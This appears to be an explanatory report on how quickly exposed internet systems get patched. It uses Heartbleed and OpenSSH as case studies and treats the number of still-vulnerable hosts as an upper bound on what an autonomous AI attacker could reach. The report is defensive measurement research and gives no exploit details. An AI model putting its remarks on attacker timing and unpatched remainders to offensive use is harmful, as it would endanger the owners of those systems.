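# How fast exposed systems get patched, and what that implies for autonomous AI attackers

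## How patching speed is measured from outside

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner did not intend, such as hand over files or run the attacker's own code. The program's maker usually responds with a patch, which is a new version of the program or a small change to the old one that removes the flaw. The patch protects a machine only after a person or an automatic updater installs it there. Across the internet, that takes weeks, months or years, and some machines are never patched.

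The delay matters most on exposed systems, which are machines or services that anyone on the internet can connect to. Researchers can contact all of these systems repeatedly and count how many still have a flaw as the number slowly falls. These counts also help estimate what an autonomous AI attacker could reach. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a multi-step task, and an autonomous AI attacker is one or more such agents carrying out most of an intrusion without step-by-step human direction. Such an attacker may be fast and may work on many targets at once, but it can use a published flaw only on systems that are still vulnerable. The number of exposed systems still vulnerable on a given day is therefore an upper limit on how many it can reach directly through that flaw.

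### From discovery to the last installation

A flaw usually enters a program by accident and can go unnoticed for years. The timeline starts when somebody recognises it as a security problem. *Modelling the Security Ecosystem* (Frei, Schatzmann and colleagues, 2009) lists the events in that timeline: discovery, public disclosure, patch release, patch installation and, somewhere among these, the appearance of an exploit, which is code or a procedure that takes advantage of the flaw.

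*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) describes what usually happens when a well-meaning researcher discovers a flaw. The researcher reports it privately to the maker and allows a fixed period, often 90 days, before the details become public. The flaw receives a CVE identifier, its number in a shared public catalogue, and the catalogue entry normally appears together with the patch. Until then, only a closed group knows about the flaw. That group may not be friendly, and it may include a government. For example, since September 2021 Chinese rules have required makers to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days. An older timeline, in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, has a separate stage called private exploitation for attacks by the discoverer and a few associates. The paper also notes that the order of events can vary.

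| Delay | From | To | Who can shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-disclosure phase | Discovery | Disclosure | Finder and maker |
| Post-disclosure phase, or patching delay | Disclosure | Patch release | Maker |
| Post-patch phase, or deployment delay | Patch release | Installation | Owner of the machine |
| Time-to-exploit | Disclosure or patch release, depending on the source | First known attack | Attacker |

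Time-to-exploit is negative when the attack came first. A flaw that attackers use before a patch exists is a zero-day.

The patching delay is often short. In *The Attack of the Clones*, Nappa, Johnson and colleagues followed 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten Windows desktop programs between 2008 and 2012, and found that patching began within a week before or after disclosure for 77% of them. Unlike the other delays, the deployment delay has no single end date, as Frei and colleagues point out, because installation dates vary by machine. For any one flaw, it can only be described as a distribution over a population of users.

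Even when an event has a definite date, public records often omit it. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, used open databases to study 3,758 flaws with evidence of real attacks. They found a disclosure date for 98%, a patch date for 15.7%, and a date on which the maker first heard of the problem for none. Most of the attack dates were days on which a catalogue had listed the flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps the best-known list of known exploited vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers have used in practice, and 287 of its entries are dated 3 November 2021 because the list opened that day. A recorded first-attack date therefore shows, at best, that the first attack happened no later than that day. No public database records when patches are installed, because each organisation keeps that date to itself, so anyone who wants installation dates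 for a whole population has to observe the systems themselves.

### Contacting every address

IPv4, the older and still dominant form of internet address, allows about 4.3 billion addresses. That is few enough to try them all, but a 2010 survey of encrypted websites took three months on three machines. *ZMap* (Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman, 2013) cut the first step of such a survey, finding which machines are listening, to under 45 minutes on one ordinary server with a fast connection. The program sends one small packet to each address without waiting for a reply or keeping a list of the addresses it has contacted. It visits the addresses in a scrambled order so that no single network receives a flood of packets at once. One packet per address found about 98% of the listening machines, and the count varied by about 3% either way with the time of day. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian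 and colleagues, 2024) counts hundreds of research papers that have used the tool.

A reply to that packet shows only that something is there. To learn what it is, the scanner returns to each address that answered and completes a handshake, the opening exchange that any ordinary client has with the service. The service's reply often contains a product name and a version number. *A Search Engine Backed by Internet-Wide Scanning* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2015) presented Censys, a search engine that repeats both steps continually, labels each record with the device model and software version where it can, and lets others search the results. Its scanners don't try passwords or run exploits.

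A scanner can use such a record to decide whether a machine has a particular flaw in two ways. It can compare the version number with the maker's list of affected versions, which takes little work and applies to any flaw with such a list. Or it can send a request, meant to be harmless, to which patched and unpatched software respond differently. This gives better evidence, but someone has to design the request, and Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Censys*, describe that work as highly manual, sometimes impossible, and often done in a hurry after a flaw has become public. The requests can also still cause problems. One of their probes complied fully with its protocol but triggered a bug in some Juniper routers, and they had to stop using it until the company released a patch.

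An early example is a 2013 scan for flaws in software for UPnP, a protocol that home devices use to find one another. The researcher HD Moore disclosed the flaws on 29 January, and the ZMap team, Durumeric and colleagues, scanned for them on 11 February. The team wrote the test in about four hours, and the scan took less than two. It found 15.7 million devices that answered from the open internet, of which 3.4 million were running a vulnerable version. Those 3.4 million were the vulnerable population, meaning all exposed systems that carry a given flaw at a given time. The team added that an attacker working in the same way could have infected all of them in about the time the scan took, far faster than the owners could react.

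Measuring how fast systems get patched requires repeated scans, and scanning has improved a good deal. Censys began with weekly scans of 11 protocols. By 2025 it was tracking 794 million services on IPv4 addresses and checking each at least once a day. After a new flaw is published, it scans the relevant services more often for several weeks. Its staff estimate that it detects 98% of services on the ten most common ports (the numbered channels on which services listen) but 62% across all 65,000 ports.

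### The survival curve

The natural way to summarise repeated scans comes from medicine, where it describes how long patients live. Let T be the time at which a randomly chosen machine from the original vulnerable population gets its patch. The survival function is

S(t) = Pr[T > t],

the probability that the machine is still unpatched at time t. Plotted against time this is the survival curve. It starts at 1 and can only fall. The half-life is the time at which it reaches one half, so that half the machines have the patch and half do not. Other milestones work the same way, and they can lie a long way from the half-life. For Google's Chrome browser, which updated itself automatically, Nappa and colleagues found a typical half-life of 15 days, yet 90% of the machines took 246 days.

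Suppose 100,000 hosts (machines on a network) are vulnerable, the half-life is 30 days, and each unpatched host has the same chance of being patched each day. The fraction still vulnerable after t days is then S(t) = 2^(−t/30). About 91,200 hosts are still vulnerable after 4 days, and 25,000 after 60 days, or two half-lives.

Real populations of vulnerable hosts rarely shrink to zero like this. Some owners have forgotten the machine, some run end-of-life software that the maker no longer fixes, and some cannot tolerate the interruption. Suppose that 20% of the hosts never get the patch and the other 80% keep the 30-day half-life. After 60 days, 40,000 hosts are still unpatched: the 20,000 that never will be, plus a quarter of the other 80,000. The hosts that never get the patch are the unpatched remainder, which stays exposed after patching has nearly stopped. It now takes about 42 days for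 half of all hosts to be patched, so a quoted half-life means little unless the reader knows whether it covers every host or only those that eventually get patched.

A count of open hosts on a single day doesn't show how long they had been open. Total exposure includes that time and is measured in host-days, where one host-day is one host open for one day. It equals the area under the curve multiplied by the starting number of hosts. If the half-life is h days and every host is eventually patched, the area under the whole curve is h divided by the natural logarithm of 2. With h = 30, that is 43.3 days per host, or about 4.3 million host-days for the 100,000 hosts. The 43.3 days is also the average time to patch, which is longer than the half-life because the slow hosts raise the average.

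| | 30-day half-life, all patch | 30-day half-life, 20% never patch | 15-day half-life, all patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open after 4 days | 91,200 | 92,900 | 83,100 |
| Open after 60 days | 25,000 | 40,000 | 6,250 |
| Open after 180 days | 1,600 | 21,250 | 24 |
| Host-days in the first year | 4.3 million | 10.8 million | 2.2 million |

Patching twice as fast leaves far fewer hosts exposed by day 60 but makes little difference by day 4. In all three columns, most of the original population is still unpatched for an attacker who is ready within days of disclosure. The number of hosts open to an attacker who arrives half a year late depends almost entirely on the remainder, which also accounts for about two thirds of the first year's host-days in the middle column. Early exposure and the remainder are separate problems for defenders, and a single half-life describes neither very well.

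The smooth formula is a simplification. It assumes that a host still unpatched after 60 days is as likely to be patched the next day as it was on the first day, but an owner who has waited two months will probably keep waiting. Measured curves tend to drop steeply and then flatten, so the date of the first scan matters. The UPnP scan came 13 days after disclosure and missed the owners who patched fastest, so its curve makes patching look slower than it was across the whole population.

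### Where the counts go wrong

Scans that rely on version numbers make systematic errors. Many Linux distributors backport security fixes, which means they add the fix to the version their customers already run without changing the version number a scan sees, so the scan counts a patched server as vulnerable. For OpenSSH, a widely used remote-login program, correcting for this matters enough to need separate treatment. Some administrators also configure their servers to give no version at all, and a scan then has to drop those servers or guess. If the administrators who hide version numbers also patch promptly, dropping their servers makes the internet look less patched than it is.

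One public address does not always correspond to one machine. A home or office router can put dozens of machines behind a single address, and a scan sees at most the few services the router lets through. A long survey can also count the same machine repeatedly if its provider gives it a new address every few days. Moore's UPnP count was far higher than the ZMap team's, and he acknowledged that his scans had run for five months without correcting for this. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned every day for a year for Ollama, a program people use to run AI language models on their own machines. They collected 152,137 addresses in total, but about 13,000 answered on an average day. Scans that go from address to address also miss many large websites, because those sites respond only to visitors who ask for them by name.

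Some of the systems that respond to internet scans are fake. Security teams set up honeypots, which are decoys that imitate vulnerable servers and record attacks. In *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) counted exposed servers that store medical images, and their count fell by 39% once they removed decoys, malformed replies and similar artefacts. Careless labelling can inflate counts even more. When Censys staff compared search engines in 2024, their competitor Shodan listed 216,000 systems as running CODESYS, a kind of industrial control software, but only about 2,600 of them responded as CODESYS should. Censys has an obvious interest in that comparison, but the check is simply to connect again and see whether the service completes the right handshake.

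The hardest error to correct comes from machines that disappear between scans. A server that no longer answers may have moved to a new address, blocked the scanner, or gone offline temporarily or for good, but a simple count of open hosts falls just as if it had been patched. In *Exposed by Design* (2026), which covers servers that connect AI models to outside tools and data, 193 of the 464 servers confirmed in one scanning run were missing three days later. Xu and colleagues tracked five known flaws in Ollama servers and saw only 0.43% to 2.90% of the addresses with old versions upgrade in place. The improvement they saw came mainly from old addresses leaving and new ones arriving with different versions.

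If a first scan finds 1,000 vulnerable hosts and a second finds 500 still open, 100 patched and 400 not answering, the share still open depends on how the analyst treats the missing 400. It is 50% if they count as patched, 90% if they count as open, and 83% if they are excluded. Nappa and colleagues used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard method in survival analysis for such cases. It includes each host for as long as the observer can see it, then drops it from the calculation without counting it as repaired. This works if hosts disappear for reasons unrelated to patching. The two are probably related when owners take a machine offline because of the flaw, or replace it with a new, patched one at another address.

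Internet search engines also need a rule for when to treat an unresponsive service as gone. Censys marks a service as doubtful after one failed contact and removes it after 72 hours. Durumeric and colleagues note in their 2025 account that keeping dead entries longer would make owners look slower to fix their systems than they are. Removing entries quickly, however, drops machines that are only temporarily offline.

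Data collected on the machines themselves avoids several of these problems and can give a very different answer. Earlier researchers used the browser versions reported by visitors to a popular website and concluded that 97% of active Chrome installations were up to date within 21 days. Nappa and colleagues' figure of 246 days to reach 90% comes from security software on the machines, which also recorded copies of Chrome that people had installed but hardly ever opened. Both figures are right, but they describe different populations. An internet-wide scan covers a third population, software that accepts connections from the internet, and can't detect browsers or anything behind a company's firewall.

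### Exposed, vulnerable, exploitable, compromised

News reports about a new flaw often give one large number without making clear what it counts. The largest number available is usually the count of exposed systems, which includes every machine that runs the product and answers from the internet, patched or not. In the UPnP case, 15.7 million systems were exposed and 3.4 million were vulnerable. Yaben and colleagues found 3,979 genuine medical-image servers, 1,551 of which had known, remotely exploitable flaws. But all 3,979 accepted connections from anyone without a password, so the other servers were also at risk, and patching would not fix that.

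Even fewer machines are exploitable in practice. The flaw may be in an optional feature that the owner has turned off. A filtering rule in a firewall, or in a network service in front of the machine, may block the attack even though the software is unpatched. Operating system defences also make some flaws unreliable to exploit. Scans detect little of this, and a conclusive test would often amount to an attack. Nappa and colleagues state that their curves show the opportunity for exploitation and do not count successful attacks, and the same is true of nearly every survival curve drawn from scans.

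A compromised machine is one that an attacker has entered. Evidence of this comes from other sources: traces visible from outside, victims' investigations, or sometimes the attacker's own records. The number of compromised machines depends on how many attackers tried, how soon, and what they were after, so it can be tiny even when a huge number of machines are vulnerable. It can also keep rising while the survival curve falls. If an intruder gets in on day 3 and the owner installs the patch on day 10, the scan records a repair on day 10, and the intruder may still be inside.

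## Heartbleed, 2014: a patch followed across the whole internet

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that web servers use to encrypt connections. Anyone who could connect to a vulnerable server could read pieces of its memory, which could include passwords and the private key that proves the server's identity. The flaw was widespread because the popular web servers Apache and Nginx rely on OpenSSL, which had shipped the faulty feature, switched on by default, since March 2012. Heartbleed was similar in reach to PHP2Shell, the October 2026 flaw in most of the world's web servers.

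Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, found the flaw on 21 March 2014. Google patched its own servers the same day and told the OpenSSL developers on 1 April. A second firm, Codenomicon, found the flaw independently on 2 April. When the developers learned that two groups had found it, they decided to release a patch. It came out on 7 April at 17:49 UTC, with the public announcement. Some Linux distributors, including Red Hat and Debian, had less than a day's warning. Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper had none, so many of their customers had to wait for a fix they could install.

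### The scans and the missing first two days

In *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues tracked the million most visited websites, as ranked by Alexa, and the whole IPv4 internet, from which they drew a new random sample of 1% of addresses every eight hours. They tested servers with a request that vulnerable ones answered and patched ones ignored, and that read no private memory. Because of a bug, the scanner recorded a server as safe when the test timed out. The team compared full scans a week apart and estimated that the bug wrongly marked between 6.5% and 10.5% of hosts as safe, so the true numbers of vulnerable servers were somewhat higher than the published ones.

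The scans started on 9 April, 48 hours after disclosure, when many owners had already patched, so the team had to estimate the initial share of vulnerable sites from indirect evidence. On 9 April, 60% of the popular sites with HTTPS (the encrypted form of web traffic) supported the faulty feature, and 91% of those ran server software known to be affected, which gives an upper bound of 55%. The lower bound came from a survey taken before the disclosure, in which 32.6% of sites supported newer versions of the encryption protocol, which were added to OpenSSL in the same release as the flaw. Of those sites, 72.7% ran affected server software, which gives 24%. Codenomicon's widely repeated figure of 66% was just the combined market share of Apache and Nginx.

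| Share of HTTPS servers vulnerable | Popular sites | All of IPv4 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April (disclosure) | 24–55%, estimated | no estimate |
| 9 April | 11.5% | 6.0% |
| 4 June | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| Left on 4 June, out of those open on 9 April | 27% | 32% |
| Left on 4 June, out of those open at disclosure | 6–13% | unknown |

About half of the vulnerable popular sites had patched within two days using the lower starting figure, and nearly four fifths using the higher one. The half-life was therefore about two days at most, compared with 15 days for Chrome in Nappa and colleagues' study. A curve that starts on 9 April leaves out these early patches, so more than a quarter of popular sites seem to remain unpatched after eight weeks, instead of 6–13%.

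### Popular sites and everyone else

The most visited sites patched fastest. At least 44 of the top 100 had been vulnerable. Mustafa Al-Bassam scanned the top 10,000 sites 22 hours after disclosure and found only five of the top 100 still vulnerable, including Yahoo. A day later, none were. On 9 April, the highest-ranked site that still had the flaw ranked 689th. Across the top million, most of the remaining repairs came within two weeks, and the share of sites still vulnerable then barely changed between 26 April and early June.

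On the wider internet the decline was more uneven. From 22 to 23 April, the vulnerable share fell from 4.6% to 2.6% because a few hosting companies had patched in bulk. On 9 April, ten networks held 57% of all vulnerable HTTPS hosts but only 8.6% of HTTPS hosts overall, and one company, Minotavar Computers, had 18.5% of the vulnerable ones. Many of its addresses served only Apache's default page, which appears before anyone has put up a website. A survival curve for the whole internet can therefore depend on the decisions of a handful of administrators, and some of the addresses in it may have hosted little.

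The absolute numbers are less certain than the percentages. Durumeric and colleagues estimated 2.0 million vulnerable HTTPS hosts on 9 April. Kudelski Security (2014), a Swiss company that scanned the whole address space on each of the next four days, found about 1.5 million out of 30 million. Robert Graham of Errata Security found 615,268 out of 28.6 million in that first week, according to the text of his post that Zeus News carried. All three tested fairly directly for the same flaw within days of one another, but their results differ by a factor of three. Graham pointed out that he had counted addresses, millions of which lead to shared machines that distribute traffic. TechRadar's *Heartbleed vulnerability still affects 320k servers* reported that he repeated the scan a month later and found about 320,000, but thought the true number might be higher because firewalls had blocked him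 and his connection was congested.

### Attacks within a day

Durumeric and colleagues searched recorded network traffic from three research institutions in California and a honeypot on Amazon's cloud for attempts to exploit the flaw. They found none from before disclosure. The first came on 8 April at 15:18 UTC, 21 hours and 29 minutes after the announcement, from a machine at the University of Latvia that targeted 13 hosts at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

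Al-Bassam's scan took place 42 minutes later, so it shows roughly what the earliest attackers could target. Of the 4,317 sites in the top 10,000 that used HTTPS, 630 were still vulnerable, or about one in seven. An attacker ready within an hour of disclosure would have found far more, including some of the most valuable sites on the internet, which were patched during that first day. For a flaw like this, an attacker gains most from speed in the first hours, and one who is ready on day 20 would find nearly the same set of vulnerable sites as one who is ready on day 40.

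By the end of April the team had recorded 5,948 attempts from 692 sources, but about two thirds of the attempts came from two services that let people test whether a site was safe. Seven attackers succeeded against 12 hosts, excluding the honeypot. Very few sources seemed to be targeting the entire internet, so although the vulnerable population was large in 2014, there was relatively little systematic effort to exploit all of it.

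The evidence on attacks before disclosure is incomplete because the laboratory had kept full traffic for only some months of the two years in which the flaw existed, and the honeypot's records began in November 2013. These records would probably show widespread scanning in the periods they covered, but not a careful attacker with a few chosen targets elsewhere. By 15 April, soon after disclosure, Netcraft, a British company that surveys the web, was citing reports of break-ins at Canada's tax agency and the parents' forum Mumsnet. Some researchers also believe that attackers used Heartbleed to steal 4.5 million healthcare records, according to SecurityWeek. CISA did not add the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities until 4 May 2022, according to CVELogic's *CVE-2014-0160*.

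### Replacing keys and certificates

Installing the patch stopped further leaks but could not undo earlier ones. The worst loss was the server's private key. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a file that ties the site's name to a public key and is signed by a trusted company called a certificate authority. Only the holder of the matching private key can use the certificate. A thief who copied that key before the patch could still impersonate the site afterwards and decrypt recorded traffic from connections that lacked a protection called forward secrecy. In May 2014, only 44% of the connections the researchers observed had this protection.

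The owner therefore also had to generate a new key, get a new certificate for it, and ask the authority to revoke the old certificate so that browsers would reject it. The last step is easy to overlook. As Netcraft's *Heartbleed certificate revocation tsunami yet to arrive* explained, a site with a new key and certificate can still be impersonated as long as the old certificate remains valid.

Durumeric and colleagues tracked the popular sites that were still vulnerable on 9 April. Out of every 1,000, about 730 installed the patch within a month and 101 replaced the certificate. Fourteen of those 101 reused the old private key, which made the new certificate useless as a defence. Only 19 out of every 1,000 revoked the old certificate. At most 2% of the sites had therefore finished the whole repair, although a scan for the flaw would have shown nearly three quarters of them as fixed.

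These were the slower owners, so the figures are worse than for websites in general. In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014), Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues counted vulnerable certificates across the top million sites and found that after three weeks, over 73% had not been reissued and over 87% had not been revoked. According to their summary of the work, 60% of the sites that did reissue left the old certificate in force, and a fifth of those old certificates had two or more years left before they expired. A year after Heartbleed, Hackett (2015) reported in *On Heartbleed’s anniversary, 3 of 4 big companies are still vulnerable* that most large companies had not completed the repair, though that figure came from Venafi, a firm that sold certificate management.

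Part of the explanation is that the second repair was manual. Zhang and colleagues saw revocations drop sharply at weekends, even in the first days of the emergency. Dumitraș (2014), one of the team, thought that many administrators did not understand why a new certificate was not enough. Uncertainty about whether keys had been stolen probably played a part too. In 2008 a flaw in the Debian version of OpenSSL had produced keys that anyone could guess, so owners knew theirs were bad. Durumeric and colleagues found that owners patched Heartbleed faster than the Debian flaw but replaced certificates more slowly, perhaps because replacing a key that might have been stolen seemed less urgent. Revocation was also expensive for the authorities, who had to distribute long lists of bad certificates to browsers. Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of other companies' websites, put the cost of revoking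 its customers' certificates at around $400,000 a month in extra traffic.

Nobody knows how many keys attackers took, and scans for the flaw could not show this. The number of sites open to impersonation could therefore have been far smaller than the number with unrevoked certificates.

### An experiment with warnings

By late April patching had largely stalled, and the researchers tried writing to the owners. A full scan on 24 April had found 588,686 vulnerable hosts. More than half were embedded devices, such as printers, firewalls and cameras, which the researchers excluded because many had no patch yet. They also excluded addresses registered to Amazon and to RIPE, the European address registry, because neither managed the machines directly. That left roughly 150,000 hosts. For each one, they looked up the network's published contact for abuse complaints.

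They then randomly divided these contacts into two halves. Group A received an email on 28 April with a list of its vulnerable hosts, a description of the flaw and a link to a recovery guide. Group B served as the control group until it received the same email on 7 May. The team scanned the listed hosts every eight hours and counted a contact as having begun to patch once one host on its list was fixed.

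After 24 hours, 20.6% of Group A had begun patching, compared with 10.8% of Group B. After eight days, the figures were 39.5% and 26.8%. Group A's rate was then 47% higher, and with more than 2,000 contacts in each group, chance is not a plausible explanation. Group B caught up after its own warning, and both groups levelled off at about 57%.

Replies were a poor guide to what people did. More than three quarters of Group A never answered, yet 59% of those silent contacts had patched something within three weeks. Of the 59 replies that a human had clearly written, 54 were friendly and two questioned whether the scan was legal. All seventeen operators who filled in a short survey had known about Heartbleed and taken some action before the email arrived. They usually still had vulnerable machines because they did not control them directly or their own scans had missed them, and the email gave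 them a list of those machines' addresses.

The 47% counts every contact who patched at least one server, so a company with thousands of vulnerable servers qualified by fixing one. The share of servers patched was probably much smaller. Between 24 April and 1 May, a week that included the first mailing, only 0.36% of the vulnerable servers that kept their certificate and completed the second test were patched. That figure also covers devices and owners the team had not yet warned, so it does not measure the effect of the emails.

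The design has other limits. No unwarned group remained after 7 May, so it is unknown how many of the 57% would eventually have acted without a warning. The experiment also provides no evidence about embedded devices, which made up most of the vulnerable hosts. The researchers noted that Heartbleed's fame may have made people more willing to act on a stranger's email. Later notification attempts have had mixed results. For example, *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026) describes reporting 5,806 hosts to their operators and seeing little change.

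### The remainder, nine years on

| Date | Vulnerable, worldwide | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | 377,221 | Knownsec, own scan |
| November 2015 | 238,000 | Shodan |
| January 2017 | 180,000–200,000 | Shodan |
| November 2020 | 204,878 | Shodan |
| 2023 | almost 200,000 | Rezilion, from Shodan data |

The 2015 scan comes from Knownsec's *Annual Global Census on "Heartbleed" Vulnerability*. The 2023 figure comes from the security firm Rezilion, as reported in The Stack's *15 million exposed to known exploited vulnerabilities*. It is more than three years old, so it is weak evidence of how many systems remain vulnerable in late 2026. Taken at face value, the series shows almost no progress after 2017.

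The flat curve deserves some suspicion. All but the first count depend on Shodan, and Technology Decisions' *180,000 servers still vulnerable to Heartbleed* reported that Shodan's total fell by about 20,000 in eight days in January 2017. That drop is larger than the whole difference between the 2020 and 2023 figures. Kopriva (2020), who obtained the 2020 figure for *Heartbleed, BlueKeep and other vulnerabilities that didn't disappear*, tested a small subset of Shodan's results for various flaws by hand and found that most were right. In *How quickly do we patch?*, Kopriva (2025) warned that Shodan's counts can jump for technical reasons and that its methods can err in both directions. Some of the machines may also be honeypots. The order of magnitude, somewhere above 100,000 in 2023, is probably right. The flatness of the curve is less certain, and a steady total could also hide old machines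 going offline while new ones with old software come online.

The machines that stayed vulnerable were unrepresentative of the original population. Six months after disclosure, Graham was finding mostly cameras, storage devices, home routers and forgotten virtual machines in data centres, including 9,000 Hikvision cameras, according to Vice's *Six months later systems are still vulnerable to Heartbleed*. An attacker might still want a camera as a foothold in a network, but other surviving machines hold very little. Austria's computer emergency team, CERT.at (2017), checked the country's web domains and found 809 vulnerable domains, about half the total, on one server and another 480 on a second. The first server hosted unused domains, and the second displayed only a for-sale notice.

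## OpenSSH: five years of server updates

Most flaws get much less attention than Heartbleed, which owners patched under unusual pressure. To see how people maintain servers in ordinary years, researchers need a program that runs on many exposed systems and lets outsiders see which patches it has.

Administrators use OpenSSH for remote login, so it often accepts connections from the whole internet. In *OpenSSH deployment trivia*, Noodén (2026) used Shodan's data to count OpenSSH on 16.3 million of the 18.1 million hosts that answered on the standard SSH port, or just over 90%.

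*Longitudinal Study of Internet-Facing OpenSSH Update Patterns* (West and Moore, 2022) uses roughly weekly Censys snapshots from October 2015 to December 2020. West and Moore did no scanning of their own. They had also collected data on web and file-transfer servers. *Towards Outcome-Based Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Moore, 2022) explains that they chose OpenSSH because they could often tell whether a server had its security patches even when the software was old.

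### Patches behind an old version number

An OpenSSH server begins each connection by sending a banner, a line of text that includes its version number. On Ubuntu, a Linux distribution, the banner usually includes Ubuntu's build number too. West and Moore looked up the date of each build in Ubuntu's public release records. In one of their examples, the OpenSSH version dates from October 2017, but the Ubuntu build dates from March 2019 and contains the fixes Ubuntu had added to that older version in the meantime.

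The researchers first measured the age of a server's software as the number of days since its OpenSSH version was released. But a three-year-old version may still be the latest, so they switched to counting the days since a newer version had replaced it, with zero for an up-to-date server. Finally, they applied the same count to the Ubuntu build instead of the OpenSSH version.

The last step changed the result for Ubuntu servers, which made up 4.8 million of the 14.7 million OpenSSH servers in the snapshot of 8 August 2020. Their OpenSSH versions suggested that about 80% were more than three years out of date, but their Ubuntu builds showed that about 80% had the latest patch. A count based on version numbers would have classed at least 3.8 million servers as neglected, when only about 1 million were behind on patches.

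West and Moore say the 80% patch immediately, but a single snapshot can't show that. The most recent fix in their list of flaws came out in February 2019, which may have given many of the servers a year and a half to install it. The factor of four may not hold outside Ubuntu. Red Hat, whose Linux versions are common in companies, backports many fixes but leaves the build number out of the banner, so West and Moore could not correct for them as they did for Ubuntu.

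### When the backport is late

The study covered 27 OpenSSH flaws published between August 2015 and the end of 2019. For each, West and Moore found the affected versions in the US National Vulnerability Database, then read Ubuntu's change records to see which builds had the fix. That let them count the vulnerable Ubuntu servers in every snapshot.

OpenSSH's developers typically released a fix five days before the flaw's official publication date. Ubuntu typically backported the fix 12 days after that date, but five backports took more than nine months. Seven of the 27 flaws never got a backport, although it was disputed whether one of those seven was a flaw.

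CVE-2016-10009 was one of the slow cases. OpenSSH's developers fixed it in December 2016, and the database entry appeared on 4 January 2017, but Ubuntu's backport came out 383 days after that entry, on 22 January 2018. During that year the number of vulnerable servers kept growing, presumably because people were setting up new machines with the same version. More than a million machines received the backport soon after its release, and others followed over months and years.

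West and Moore saw the same pattern for other flaws. Updates spread when Ubuntu released a backport, while publishing the flaw or the developers' own fix had little effect. Most owners, or the automatic updaters on their machines, probably install what the distributor offers and rarely look for fixes elsewhere. For these servers, a survival curve that starts at disclosure can stay flat for a year before falling.

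Almost every Ubuntu server had at least one published OpenSSH flaw for nearly the whole period. Counting only the 20 flaws with a backport, the share of vulnerable servers rarely fell below about 60%. Some of this was beyond the owners' control, so West and Moore also measured the share of servers whose owners had not installed an available backport. That share was usually between 40% and 80%, with a low of nearly 20% in early 2018. It stayed high when several backports came out in quick succession.

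A simple calculation shows why. Suppose an outdated server has the same chance of being updated each day, with a half-life of 30 days, and each update brings it fully up to date. If a new patch comes out every 180 days, 24% of servers are outdated on average. With a new patch every 30 days, the average is 72%, even though owners update just as quickly. AI that finds more flaws could therefore leave more servers exposed even if the half-life for each patch stays the same.

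The share of servers with at least one flaw is much higher than the share an attacker could break into through OpenSSH. The 27 flaws had severity scores from 1.9 to 8.5 out of 10, and only nine scored 7 or more. At least six of the 27 were in the client programs that people use to log in or copy files, which an attacker cannot reach by connecting to the server.

### Cloud customers and large organisations

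To compare operators, West and Moore used the cloud address ranges that Amazon, Microsoft and Google publish. Because these ranges dated from 2021, West and Moore checked them against ten older snapshots of a commercial address database and dropped any addresses that conflicted, which removed an average of 3.6% of Amazon's addresses. The three clouds hosted about a third of the Ubuntu servers.

Servers in all three clouds received patches faster than servers elsewhere, and Google's had the best record. This advantage was limited to backports, and cloud servers did about as badly as the rest when a flaw could be removed only by moving to a newer OpenSSH version. Some of the advantage may also come from cloud customers replacing servers, which they often do instead of keeping old ones running. West and Moore counted servers in each snapshot without following individual machines, so they could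 not tell replacement from patching.

Murciano-Goroff, Greenstein and Zhuo studied organisations' web servers and also found that cloud hosting shortened the delay before an update, while technically complex websites lengthened it. News that an update fixed a severe flaw did not make firms install it sooner. NBER's *Software Vulnerability Management*, which summarises the work, reports that in an average month between 2000 and 2018, 68% of organisations using the Apache web server had servers with known severe flaws. The data included version numbers from archived websites, so backports may have inflated that figure.

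There is less evidence on how patching varies with the size of an organisation. West and Moore matched address blocks to companies but published no comparison by size. More recently, Haque, Vinberg and colleagues at the security company Bitsight checked 1.52 million SSH hosts on one day in February 2026 for an encryption method designed to withstand quantum computers (*Empirical Study of Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Status in SSH Infrastructure*, 2026). OpenSSH has included such a method by default since 2022, so its presence is a rough sign of recent software.

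About 45% of the hosts had the feature. Of the 27,012 organisations in the data, about 60% had it on almost none of their hosts and 23% on nearly all. Revenue and number of employees made little difference, but organisations with many addresses were less likely to have it everywhere. These figures measure only the adoption of new versions, since an older Ubuntu server with every backported fix would still lack the feature.

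The credit-rating company Moody's found a much larger difference when it looked for old, unpatched flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. SecureWorld's *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows* reports that 78% of the organisations with the most internet-facing systems (the top tenth) had at least one such flaw, compared with 7.2% of the bottom tenth. The number of systems alone could explain this gap. If every system carried the same independent risk, an organisation with about 20 times as many systems as one in the bottom tenth would reach 78%, so the figures don't show that large organisations maintain each machine less well. An attacker who needs only one way in still has more chances against an organisation with more systems.

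### OpenSSH counts since 2024

On 1 July 2024 the security company Qualys disclosed regreSSHion, a flaw in OpenSSH that could give an outsider full control of a server. Several organisations quickly published estimates of how many servers were at risk.

| Source of the count | Servers counted | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Qualys | over 14 million | "potentially vulnerable" |
| Unit 42 | over 7 million | affected version range, out of 23 million |
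| Shadowserver | 4 million | vulnerable, out of about 24 million |

The first figure comes from TechTarget, the second from Palo Alto Networks Unit 42, a security research team, and the third from heise online's *regreSSHion gap*. Backports and differences between the scanners probably explain part of the gap. Ubuntu's *What you need to know about regreSSHion* dates its backport to the day of disclosure, so version numbers became misleading almost at once. Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet and warns network owners, excludes several Ubuntu and Debian builds it knows are patched. But its *INFO* page on exposed SSH servers says there is no reliable way to account for backports across distributions.

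Older software was sometimes safer, because the flaw entered OpenSSH with version 8.5. Ubuntu's older supported releases used earlier versions and did not have it.

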